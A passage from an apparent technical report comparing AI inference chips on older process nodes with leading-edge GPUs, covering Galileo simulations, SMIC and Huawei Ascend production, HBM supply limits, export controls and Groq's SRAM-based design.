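*Defying Moore* gives a gain of only 1.45 for language models between 7 nm and 3 nm, because it divides the 2.9 by the 2.0 gained between 12 nm and 7 nm. That assumes the 7 nm chip has no more bandwidth than the 12 nm one and so already spends half its time waiting for memory. A 7 nm chip with better memory would gain more from a newer node (2.2 in the table).

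Tests on real GPUs support the decode row. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) reproduces Nvidia's timings for Llama 2 13B, a small open model, reading 200 tokens and writing 200 for a single user. An A100 took 3.9 seconds and an H100, a 5 nm-class chip, took 2.4 seconds. The H100 was 1.6 times faster, which is close to its 1.7-fold advantage in bandwidth and far below its 3.2-fold advantage in arithmetic.

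The same paper then models an A100 with faster and faster memory but the same 7 nm processor. Speed rises almost in proportion to memory bandwidth up to HBM3, then levels off as the chip's cache becomes the limit. The paper concludes that an older node need not slow inference if the memory and precision are the same.

Older nodes compare best when a chip serves a single user, because larger batches need more arithmetic. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that decode at small batch sizes uses 1% or less of a chip's matrix arithmetic capacity. But with DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, arithmetic became the limit on all three of their DRAM-based designs when batches were large and contexts short. Longer contexts weakened this effect, which favours older nodes for research agents because their contexts are long.

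The GPUs in Epoch AI's idealised NVL72 rack are made on a 5 nm-class process, and the table implies that 7 nm versions of the same size would do 2.6 times less arithmetic. With the same memory and 8,000-token prompts, a 7 nm rack that did only decode would write tokens as fast as the original for up to about 1,060 users. If it also had to read the prompts, arithmetic might become the limit at about 250 users instead of 870, and peak output would then fall from 667,000 to about 250,000 tokens per second.

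The older node therefore loses little performance if other chips handle prefill. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek's service uses ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill, so the share of machines that still need fast arithmetic may be small.

### Galileo, a better design at 12 nm

Davies and Sankaralingam also explore what a designer could do with old transistors by simulating Galileo, a 12 nm chip made of many small identical tiles. Each tile has a simple processor core, a unit that does many multiplications at once, and a slice of the chip's memory. The tiles send data to where it will be used next, so cores do not have to request it, and one transmission can serve several tiles. Galileo omits much of what makes a GPU flexible, such as very large register files and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic.

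They sized one version, G7, to match the A100 and another, G5, to compete with the H100:

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit operations (trillion/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| HBM stacks | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
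| Energy per operation (pJ) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Across MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, G7 was 2.5 times faster than the A100 at inference, with 7 times the power efficiency, and 2.2 times faster at training, with 6 times the power efficiency. Since the two chips have nearly the same peak arithmetic, G7's lead comes from keeping its arithmetic units busy. G5 was 1.4 times faster than the H100 at inference, with 3.8 times the power efficiency, and 1.1 times faster at training, with 3.0 times the power efficiency. At 12 nm, a G5 with as much arithmetic as the H100 would have been larger than the biggest die a lithography machine can print.

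The efficiency figures follow the energy per operation. Per watt of rated power, G7's inference lead shrinks from 7 times to about 3 times, and G5's from 3.8 times to 1.4 times.

### From simulation to silicon

Nobody has built Galileo, so its results come from a performance model and estimates of each component's power, whereas the GPU results come from real machines. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) concedes that designs that look great in simulation often do worse as real chips, and suggests that a new chip team aim for a twofold gain and settle for 1.5-fold. But he repeats the Galileo results without discounting them and concludes that "Architecture now dominates process".

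Google's TPU v4 is a useful check because Google has built this specialised AI chip, and it uses the same 7 nm node as the A100. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that the A100 drew 30% to 90% more power than the TPU, so the specialised design saved a good deal of power, but far less than sevenfold. The paper suggests reasons similar to those behind Galileo. The TPU has four times as much on-chip SRAM and a register file a hundredth the size, and its matrix units use each input 128 times, compared with 4 on the A100.

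Galileo's lead may not carry over to decode at all. The design needs less bandwidth because it reuses data well and runs efficiently in small batches, but each decode step has to read the weights again. G7 uses the same kind of memory as the A100, but has two stacks instead of five and runs them at a lower clock speed. It would therefore have less than 40% of the A100's bandwidth, and could generate tokens for a single user less than half as fast. A designer could add stacks, but then the chip would use as much HBM as a GPU, even though it avoids EUV.

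The benchmarks also poorly represent the models that do research in 2026. They include image recognition, speech recognition, recommendations and BERT, but no long-context mixture-of-experts model. Davies and Sankaralingam argue that GPT-3 and Llama 2 are built much like BERT. That is fair for the individual operations, but BERT doesn't generate text one token at a time as GPT-3 and Llama 2 do. They also study only one chip at a time, whereas Kimi K2.6 would need at least 16 G5s to hold its 500 GB of weights, before any KV caches, and the time those chips spent exchanging results would reduce the design's performance.

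GPUs have improved since then too. The H100 beat G5 at training BERT because it can do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The article gives specifications for a 350 W version of the H100, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 700 W version at about 990 trillion operations per second, 31% more. The same survey lists Nvidia's later Blackwell chips at 9,000 to 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. A GPU's matrix units also give it part of a specialised chip's advantage. Jouppi (2025) explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* that such units fetch a number once and use it many times, which in Google's TPUs cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold compared with an ordinary processor.

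These improvements narrow Galileo's lead over GPUs, but they do not show that newer transistors are essential, because a 12 nm chip could also use 8-bit arithmetic. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that peak performance per rated watt rose 29-fold between the 16 nm TPU v2 of 2017 and Ironwood in 2025. Going from 16 nm to 3 nm would give a factor of three by the table's power row, and 8-bit arithmetic gives another factor of two. The remaining factor of about five suggests how much design, memory and packaging can contribute.

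The gains were also uneven. Performance per watt rose only 6% from TPU v4 to v5p and then 5.6-fold from v5p to Ironwood. Measurements from Google's data centres show a similar pattern, with carbon emissions per operation falling 1.2-fold and then 3.7-fold. Steady progress in transistors would not produce such jumps.

### The energy penalty

Older measurements show which parts of a chip benefit from a new node. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 picojoules (pJ) at 45 nm to 1.31 pJ at 7 nm, while an access to ordinary external DRAM stayed at 1,300 pJ. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites the same line of measurements and adds that small SRAM accesses improved by 1.3 to 2.4 times and wires by less than two times.

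The few estimates that reach 3 nm come from models. In *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), an automated design tool produced a 3 nm design with 48 times the performance of its 28 nm version and 14 times the power draw, so performance per watt improved only 3.5-fold. The tool chose a different design at each node, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the transistors.

The table shows no improvement in power between 5 nm and 3 nm, which is doubtful. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that the energy of switching a transistor still falls with each node, because its capacitance shrinks even though its voltage barely does. The 1.4-fold penalty at 7 nm is therefore more likely too low than too high.

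How much that penalty adds to the electricity bill depends on where the chip uses its energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated an 8-bit multiply-and-add circuit on a 5 nm-class process and found that each operation took about 0.25 pJ. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token from a 1.7-billion-weight model takes 0.89 millijoules (mJ). On a real Nvidia B300, each token took 994 mJ with one user and 347 mJ with sixteen, so arithmetic was less than 0.3% of the total. Manohararajah and Thangarasa run a start-up that sells an alternative to GPUs, but they have not yet manufactured their chip. They estimate that careful tuning of the GPU's software would roughly halve the gap between the two.

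Arithmetic uses a larger share of the energy in a busy data centre than when a small model serves few users. Epoch AI's more realistic estimate for Kimi K2.6 was 5,600 output tokens per second per GPU. If each GPU draws about a kilowatt, that is roughly 180 mJ per output token. The GPU also processes eight input tokens for each output token. At 0.25 pJ per operation, the multiplications by weights use about 70 mJ, or 40% of the total. Four-bit arithmetic would reduce that share.

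Based on the table's figures, a 7 nm version of this GPU would use 1.4 times as much energy for arithmetic, which adds about 16% to the energy per token. If everything else in the GPU also used 1.4 times as much, the increase would be about 40%. Neither figure includes the energy used by the extra chips needed to make up for slower prefill, including their memory and overheads.

### The cost penalty

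The cost of an older node also depends on how much arithmetic the chip needs. Matching a 3 nm chip's peak arithmetic at 7 nm would take 4.7 times as much silicon, on wafers that cost 35% less by the table's figures, so the processor silicon would cost about three times as much. Memory accounts for about two-thirds of the component cost of a leading AI chip. If processor silicon made up all of the remaining third, tripling its cost would raise the total component cost by two-thirds. A decode chip could instead keep the same die area, with lower peak arithmetic and processor silicon that costs 35% less.

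That saving assumes wafers are available at such prices. Sankaralingam writes that 12 nm and 7 nm have ample capacity at several foundries, but TSMC shares its 7 nm capacity with its newer nodes. TrendForce also cites a report that TSMC plans to raise its 12, 16 and 28 nm prices by up to 10%.

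## Chips made without EUV: Huawei and SMIC

China is running the largest real-world test of AI inference on chips made without EUV. US export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, so SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its best chips using only DUV machines. Huawei, which designs the Ascend family of AI chips, increasingly depends on SMIC to make them. Huawei has also used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the test is imperfect. But it provides evidence on yields, prices and software that a simulated chip like Galileo cannot.

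### Printing 32 nm lines with 193 nm light

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm class. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, identified the process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner then measured cross-sections of the same chip for SemiAnalysis (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026).

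The finest lines on the chip are about 32 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nm. SMIC gets from one to the other with self-aligned quadruple patterning, which turns every printed line into four:

1. A DUV machine prints parallel lines 128 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. Another tool coats everything with a thin, even film, then etches straight down. This clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
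3. The factory dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, so the spacing has halved to 64 nm.
4. The factory etches this pattern into a second temporary layer and repeats steps 2 and 3, which halves the spacing again to 32 nm.
5. It transfers the finished grid into the chip and uses further exposures to remove the lines the circuit doesn't need.

The method is "self-aligned" because the edges of the old lines determine where the new ones go, so nobody has to line up four separate exposures. But small errors in the first lines or the films carry through to the final grid. In the lowest layer of wiring, Ahmad and Wagner found that line widths alternated between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm because of the two rounds.

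N+3 is in the same class as TSMC's N6, which does use EUV. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6's 107.7 million. Both processes space their transistor gates 57 nm apart, and the whole difference in density comes from N+3's rows of circuitry being 5% shorter. To fit wires into those rows, SMIC needs quadruple patterning, while TSMC's wires, about 40 nm apart, need only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SRAM cells are about the same size on both processes, so a designer of an SRAM-heavy chip would give up little memory by using SMIC.

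N+3 does worse on cost, process control and efficiency. Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple uses a much newer node and a better core design, so this comparison makes N+3 look worse than it is. Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, is a closer match. Its main core is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power, and the theoretical penalty for using 7 nm instead of 5 nm would account for most of that difference.

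SMIC can probably make denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 node could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on par with TSMC's 5 nm process, if SMIC extended quadruple patterning to more layers. Each extra quadruple-patterned layer adds masks, cost and risk of misalignment.

### Yield, cycle time and capacity

AI chips are a harder test of a process than phone chips because their dies are so much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

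yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei gives an example. If a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

Huawei seems to have worked around this by using smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, joins two dies of about 665 mm², while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, the larger die would yield 18% and the smaller 35%. The 70% starting point is only an illustration, as neither company publishes yields. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes SMIC's 7 nm-class yields as poor but gives no figure.

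Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor. TSMC takes about three months on similar nodes. A long cycle ties up money in unfinished wafers and makes engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has raised the yield, though it doesn't reduce the number of chips a factory can finish each month.

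Sources disagree about which process makes the Ascend 950. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware say N+3. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would yield too few working data-centre-sized dies to be viable, and Ahmad and Wagner, writing in June, treat its use in Ascend chips as a possibility. A teardown of a 950 would show which process was used. If Epoch AI is right, TechInsights was too pessimistic about whether Huawei would ship such a chip, though perhaps not about its production cost.

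SMIC has plenty of wafers for AI chips even at poor yields. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, so a 35% yield gives roughly 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. Making 1.5 million Ascend 950s would then take 60,000 wafers a year. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers *a month* at 7 nm and below in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Even if only 10% of the dies worked, the 1.5 million chips would take less than a third of SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity.

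That forecast may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC plans to expand fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of about 20,000. Even that would be enough for 1.5 million chips at a 35% yield. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has also directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong.

### How much Huawei makes

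Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so the computing power of Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6%.

Epoch AI arrived at the 1.5 million by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

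| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably similar to LPDDR, and probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 910C makes up a small share of the total but a larger share of the 16-bit arithmetic, and by Epoch AI's conversion it supplies nearly 40% of Huawei's 2026 computing power. SMIC and Chinese memory makers contributed little to that part of the output. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every 910B and 910C that outside investigators had obtained contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through the company Sophgo, in violation of US sanctions. The chips are still evidence of what a 7 nm-class processor can do, but not of China's ability to replace them.

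The 950 can perform 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations per second) at 4-bit precision, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI put the B300's price at roughly $40,000 and assumed $20,000 for the 950DT, which had no official price. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's chip, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The assumed price now looks much too low. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, and that the 950PR was selling for over 80,000 yuan, or about $12,000. The reported prices change the comparison:

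| Chip and price | 4-bit operations per second per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 trillion | 0.20 GB/s |
| 950DT at the assumed $20,000 | 0.10 trillion | 0.20 GB/s |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 0.05 trillion | 0.11 GB/s |
| 950PR at $12,000 | 0.17 trillion | 0.13 GB/s |

At the quoted price, the 950DT gives about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. The 950PR, with its slower and cheaper memory, now gives slightly more per dollar than the 950DT. Buyers in this market can't easily get Nvidia's chips, so these prices are weak evidence of what the 950 costs to manufacture. Reuters' sources blame the price increases on memory, since Chinese chipmakers buying HBM on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere do.

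### Why HBM limits output more than lithography

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make enough processors for over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei could find enough HBM. They expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also noted that Chinese negotiators seeking looser US export controls had asked for HBM, not lithography tools.

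Huawei relied on stockpiled HBM in 2025. Samsung alone shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them, and Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million in all. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stock in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or some other kind of memory.

To see how the constraint changes, Epoch AI modelled a Huawei that used only Chinese HBM and split Nvidia's lead into parts:

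| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from the supply of HBM. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM, while Nvidia's processors will have improved faster than Huawei's. From then on, Huawei's weaker processors will increasingly limit how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte of HBM. Part of the reason is that SMIC lacks EUV, so TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

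Epoch AI describes this as a shift from a memory constraint to a performance constraint, which is right for arithmetic. In the bandwidth rows, which are the better guide for decode, the HBM shortage is still the larger part of the gap in 2028, at 11 to 2.9. A company that wanted Ascend chips mainly to generate tokens would therefore remain short of memory for longer than Epoch AI's main finding suggests.

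The 2028 figures depend on guesses about Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose memory could be anywhere from 192 GB to 1 TB, but the total gap between Nvidia and Huawei stays above twentyfold even at the extremes of the model. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its computing output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei is also trying to make its own HBM. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design at a chip conference in February 2027. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), a market-news item, describes a stack of wafers bonded directly to one another, which avoids the need for advanced lithography. It also says Ascend 950 chips already carry Huawei's own memory.

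Huawei's dealings with customers suggest that it cannot yet make enough HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own. They were told that the next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The 950DT needs four stacks, so at that price its memory would cost about $16,000, over 40% of what Huawei charges for the card.

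A chip made on an older node can still have high memory bandwidth if it has enough HBM. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT is expected in early 2027 with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the B300's 8 TB/s.

### One processor, two kinds of memory

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR, which Huawei sells for prefill, has 128 GB of memory with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The 950DT, for decode and training, has up to 144 GB and 4 TB/s. Slow memory limits prefill less than it limits decode or training, so Huawei can make the 950PR in large numbers with ordinary memory and save its HBM for the 950DT.

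Huawei describes both memories as its own kinds of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. When production of the chip began in early 2026, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. A purported photograph of the chip also shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. This evidence is circumstantial, but 750,000 chips would be hard to explain if the memory were HBM.

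A rough calculation shows how the two versions could work together. In the idealised case from *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an NVL72 rack serving Kimi K2.6 to 870 users with 8,000-token prompts uses all its bandwidth and arithmetic, with prefill taking two-thirds of the arithmetic. Matching the rack's 576 TB/s of bandwidth would take 144 of the 950DTs, which would also have enough arithmetic for decode. Matching its prefill would take 240 of the 950PRs. So 384 Huawei chips would replace 72 of Nvidia's, if both systems ran at their specifications and communication between chips added no overhead.

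The 950PRs in this system need no HBM, but the 950DTs use as much as Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Even with the smaller 96 GB version, which has the same bandwidth, they would hold 13.8 TB, compared with 13.4 TB in the NVL72. Huawei's design therefore saves HBM only on prefill. Research agents that keep their KV caches between steps do relatively little prefill, so the design would save less HBM for them than for a chatbot.

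In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for large-scale inference of leading models, but they were considering a chip that handles all of inference. Other companies have since built accelerators that use LPDDR for decoding. Huawei's roadmap to 2029 shows no sign that it will build one.

### Larger systems, more electricity

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910Cs across 16 racks with 6,912 optical transceivers. Patel, Nishball and Xie compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72:

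| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | Almost 2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× |
| Power | 4.1× |
| Power per operation | 2.5× |
| Power per unit of bandwidth | 1.9× |

The theoretical penalty for using 7 nm instead of the GB200's 5 nm-class process is only about 1.4-fold, so the rest of the penalty must come from the chip's design, the optical links and the overhead of running so many processors. The 1.9-fold penalty per unit of bandwidth is more relevant for decode. The 2.5-fold penalty understates Huawei's disadvantage in prefill, because the GB200 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't.

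Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China can accept this because it has plenty of electricity and too few chips. Since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Distant chips have to share links, whereas all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. The SuperPoD could still suit large mixture-of-experts models, since spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to read. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the network figures needed to judge how well this works.

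### Running DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

Chinese companies already use Huawei's Ascend chips to serve a large current model. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that part of DeepSeek's official service for its V4 model has run on Huawei hardware since the model's release in April. Only Huawei's and Nvidia's software worked properly on release day, whereas only Nvidia's had done so for DeepSeek's previous major models.

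Shan and colleagues analysed a timing trace of V4 Flash, the smaller version, generating tokens on 16 processors of the 950DT type. Each layer sends a token to a shared expert, which every token uses, and to several experts chosen for that token. Huawei's software runs the shared and chosen experts in parallel, so the shared expert adds no time. It also overlaps part of the attention work with other operations. A small general-purpose processor on the chip computes how to divide the attention work, which avoids waiting for the host computer.

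The trace shows that the software is well optimised, but not how many tokens per second the chip can produce for a given cost or amount of power. Shan and colleagues held back their throughput measurements for a later comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. For the B200, they report nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 50 tokens per second per user, up from 300,000 in April on the same hardware. Software alone made that difference in six weeks, so the 950DT's specifications are a poor substitute for measuring its throughput.

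DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind. The model's attention design makes its KV cache about 50 times smaller at a million-token context. That greatly reduces the bandwidth needed for long research transcripts, though it helps Nvidia's chips too.

Training has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. So far Huawei's chips have been more useful for inference than as a full replacement for GPUs.

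ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November, for customers outside China. The project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 cards at September's prices.

### Do older nodes escape US export controls?

US export controls are based on a chip's performance, so an older node doesn't exempt it. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The Ascend 950 would score 8,000, and even the simulated 12 nm Galileo G5 would score about 9,400. The rule also covers some lower-scoring chips with high performance per square millimetre. The larger dies of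 an older node reduce that density, which makes a chip a little less likely to be covered.

A decode chip could stay below these limits by combining modest arithmetic throughput with high memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 roughly fit this description, with more memory than an H100 but far less arithmetic throughput. The US government banned its export in 2025 anyway, then indicated that it would allow sales under licence.

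A separate rule, introduced in December 2024, bars exports of standalone HBM to China, but whether HBM packaged with a processor can be exported depends on the processor's performance. According to The Information's report, smugglers exploit this by bonding HBM to processors too weak for any data centre. They ship the packages to Hong Kong and carry them into mainland China, where technicians heat them until the memory comes off. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but Patel, Nishball and Xie had described a similar route in 2025 that used a cheap 16 nm processor.

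The controls on factory equipment are tight for EUV but looser for DUV. In September 2025 ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 machines to China, even to some SMIC sites. Patel and colleagues consider those machines fully capable of making 7 nm-class chips.

### LogicFolding

SMIC cannot shrink its transistors much further without EUV, so Huawei plans to stack them. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face by joining tiny copper pads directly. Signals that would have crossed one die on long wires can then travel a short distance between the two. Shorter wires have less delay and need fewer amplifiers to keep the signal strong, which saves power and area.

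Huawei's first folded chip is a 2026 Kirin phone processor. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The chip can't achieve the last two at once, because Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz and the speed gain at full voltage.

Under the roadmap, the technique reaches the Ascend line only in 2030, with the Ascend 990. AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. If 70% of phone dies work and a factory pairs them without testing, about half of the pairs work. For 800 mm² dies with the same defect density, only about 1% of pairs work. Huawei could get more working pairs by bonding only dies that pass testing, but most of the large dies would still go to waste. Heat is also a problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend chip draws hundreds. Phones also sell in the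 tens of millions, which gives the factory plenty of practice.

Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner point out that this measure counts the transistors in every layer of a stack but the area of only one layer. Each layer would still be a 5 to 7 nm-class die, so the chip would need at least twice as much silicon and would lag a real 1.4 nm chip in efficiency and cost. Nvidia also expects to stack dies, reportedly using 1.6 nm-class transistors in 2028.

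Decode might gain more if Huawei stacked memory on top of logic. Today data enters a processor die through its edges. If the die doubles in width and height, its area quadruples but its edges double in length, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than bandwidth. Memory bonded to the face of the die could connect across its whole area, and bandwidth would then grow as fast as arithmetic capacity.

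## Models held in SRAM across many chips: Groq

SRAM is on the same die as the processor's arithmetic units, so its bandwidth doesn't depend on the length of the die's edges. Groq, an American company founded in 2016, designs chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM and have no HBM. Its first chip used a 14 nm process, which doesn't need EUV, so it avoided the shortages of both HBM and EUV. Nvidia now sells the chip's successor as a companion to GPUs that have large amounts of HBM. The successor needs EUV but still has no HBM.

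### Six transistors per bit

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter feeds the other, so the loop keeps its state for as long as it has power. The inverters use four transistors, and two more connect the loop to a pair of wires called bit lines. To read the cell, the chip turns on the two connecting transistors and senses which wire the loop pulls down. To write, it turns them on and drives the wires hard enough to flip the loop.

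A DRAM cell is smaller than an SRAM cell because it needs only one transistor and a capacitor, which holds the bit as a small charge. But all of DRAM's data has to reach the processor through a limited number of connections. SRAM can sit in hundreds of small banks across the processor, and the chip can read them all at once.

| | Groq's first chip | Groq 3 | Nvidia Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 14 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
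| Memory | 230 MB SRAM | 500 MB SRAM | 288 GB HBM |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 55–80 | 150 | 22 |
| Time to read all of it | 3–4 µs | 3.3 µs | 13 ms |
| Peak operations (trillion/s) | 750 (8-bit) | 1,200 (8-bit) | 50,000 (4-bit) |

If weights fill a chip's memory and every token needs all of them, generating a token takes at least as long as reading that memory once. A Groq 3 chip can read its entire memory about 4,000 times faster than a Rubin GPU can read its own, but it would take 576 Groq 3 chips to hold as much as one Rubin.

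SRAM has almost stopped shrinking because reading and writing require opposite things of the cell. The loop must hold its state against the wires during a read, but the wires must overpower it during a write. Daryl Seitzer of the chip-design software company Synopsys explains in Semiconductor Engineering that the access transistors and the storage transistors work against each other, so designers must balance their strengths. Small random differences between transistors upset this balance, and these differences become relatively larger as transistors shrink. Rahul Thukral, also of Synopsys, says that much of the recent saving in memory area at 2 nm comes from the control circuits around the cells, which are ordinary logic.

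Groq's 14 nm chip fits 230 MB on 725 mm², or 0.32 MB per square millimetre. Groq 3 is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. If its area is about 830 mm², it holds 0.6 MB per square millimetre, 1.9 times as much as the 14 nm chip. An ordinary circuit shrinks about fivefold between 16 nm and 5 nm, according to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*. A designer who went back to 14 nm would therefore lose about half the memory per unit area, but four-fifths of the logic. The comparison is rough because the two chips may devote different shares of their area to memory.

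Nobody has announced a 7 nm version, which a foundry could print without EUV. It would hold around 350 MB of SRAM if the gain in density came in two equal steps.

### A timetable in place of caches

While a program runs, hardware in most processors controls things such as which data stays in a cache and which of two competing requests goes first, so the program's running time can vary between runs. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross et al., 2020) describes how Groq removed this hardware and left these choices to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions.

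The chip consists of vertical strips, each of which does one thing, such as storing data, multiplying matrices or rearranging numbers. Data flows horizontally across the strips, one step per clock cycle, while instructions travel up each strip. To add two lists of numbers, the compiler schedules two reads, an addition and a write so that both lists reach the adder on the same cycle. The compiler plans 144 queues of instructions in this way and inserts waits of an exact length where something would otherwise arrive early.

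Because the hardware does so little scheduling at run time, its instruction control takes up less than 3% of the chip, which leaves more room for SRAM and arithmetic. The drawback is that the computation must be known at compile time. This works well for multiplying by fixed weights but less well for attention, because each user's KV cache has a different length and keeps growing.

The paper derives the bandwidth from the chip's layout of 88 memory strips, each with two banks that deliver 320 bytes per cycle. That comes to 56,320 bytes per cycle, or 55 TiB/s at an assumed clock speed of 1 GHz. Groq (2022) advertises up to 80 TB/s for the same chip, without a derivation, even though its specifications assume a slower clock of 900 MHz. The lower figure is safer, but even it overstates how fast weights reach the arithmetic units, because the data paths carry 20 TiB/s in each half of the chip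 and must carry results as well as weights.

### An assembly line of chips

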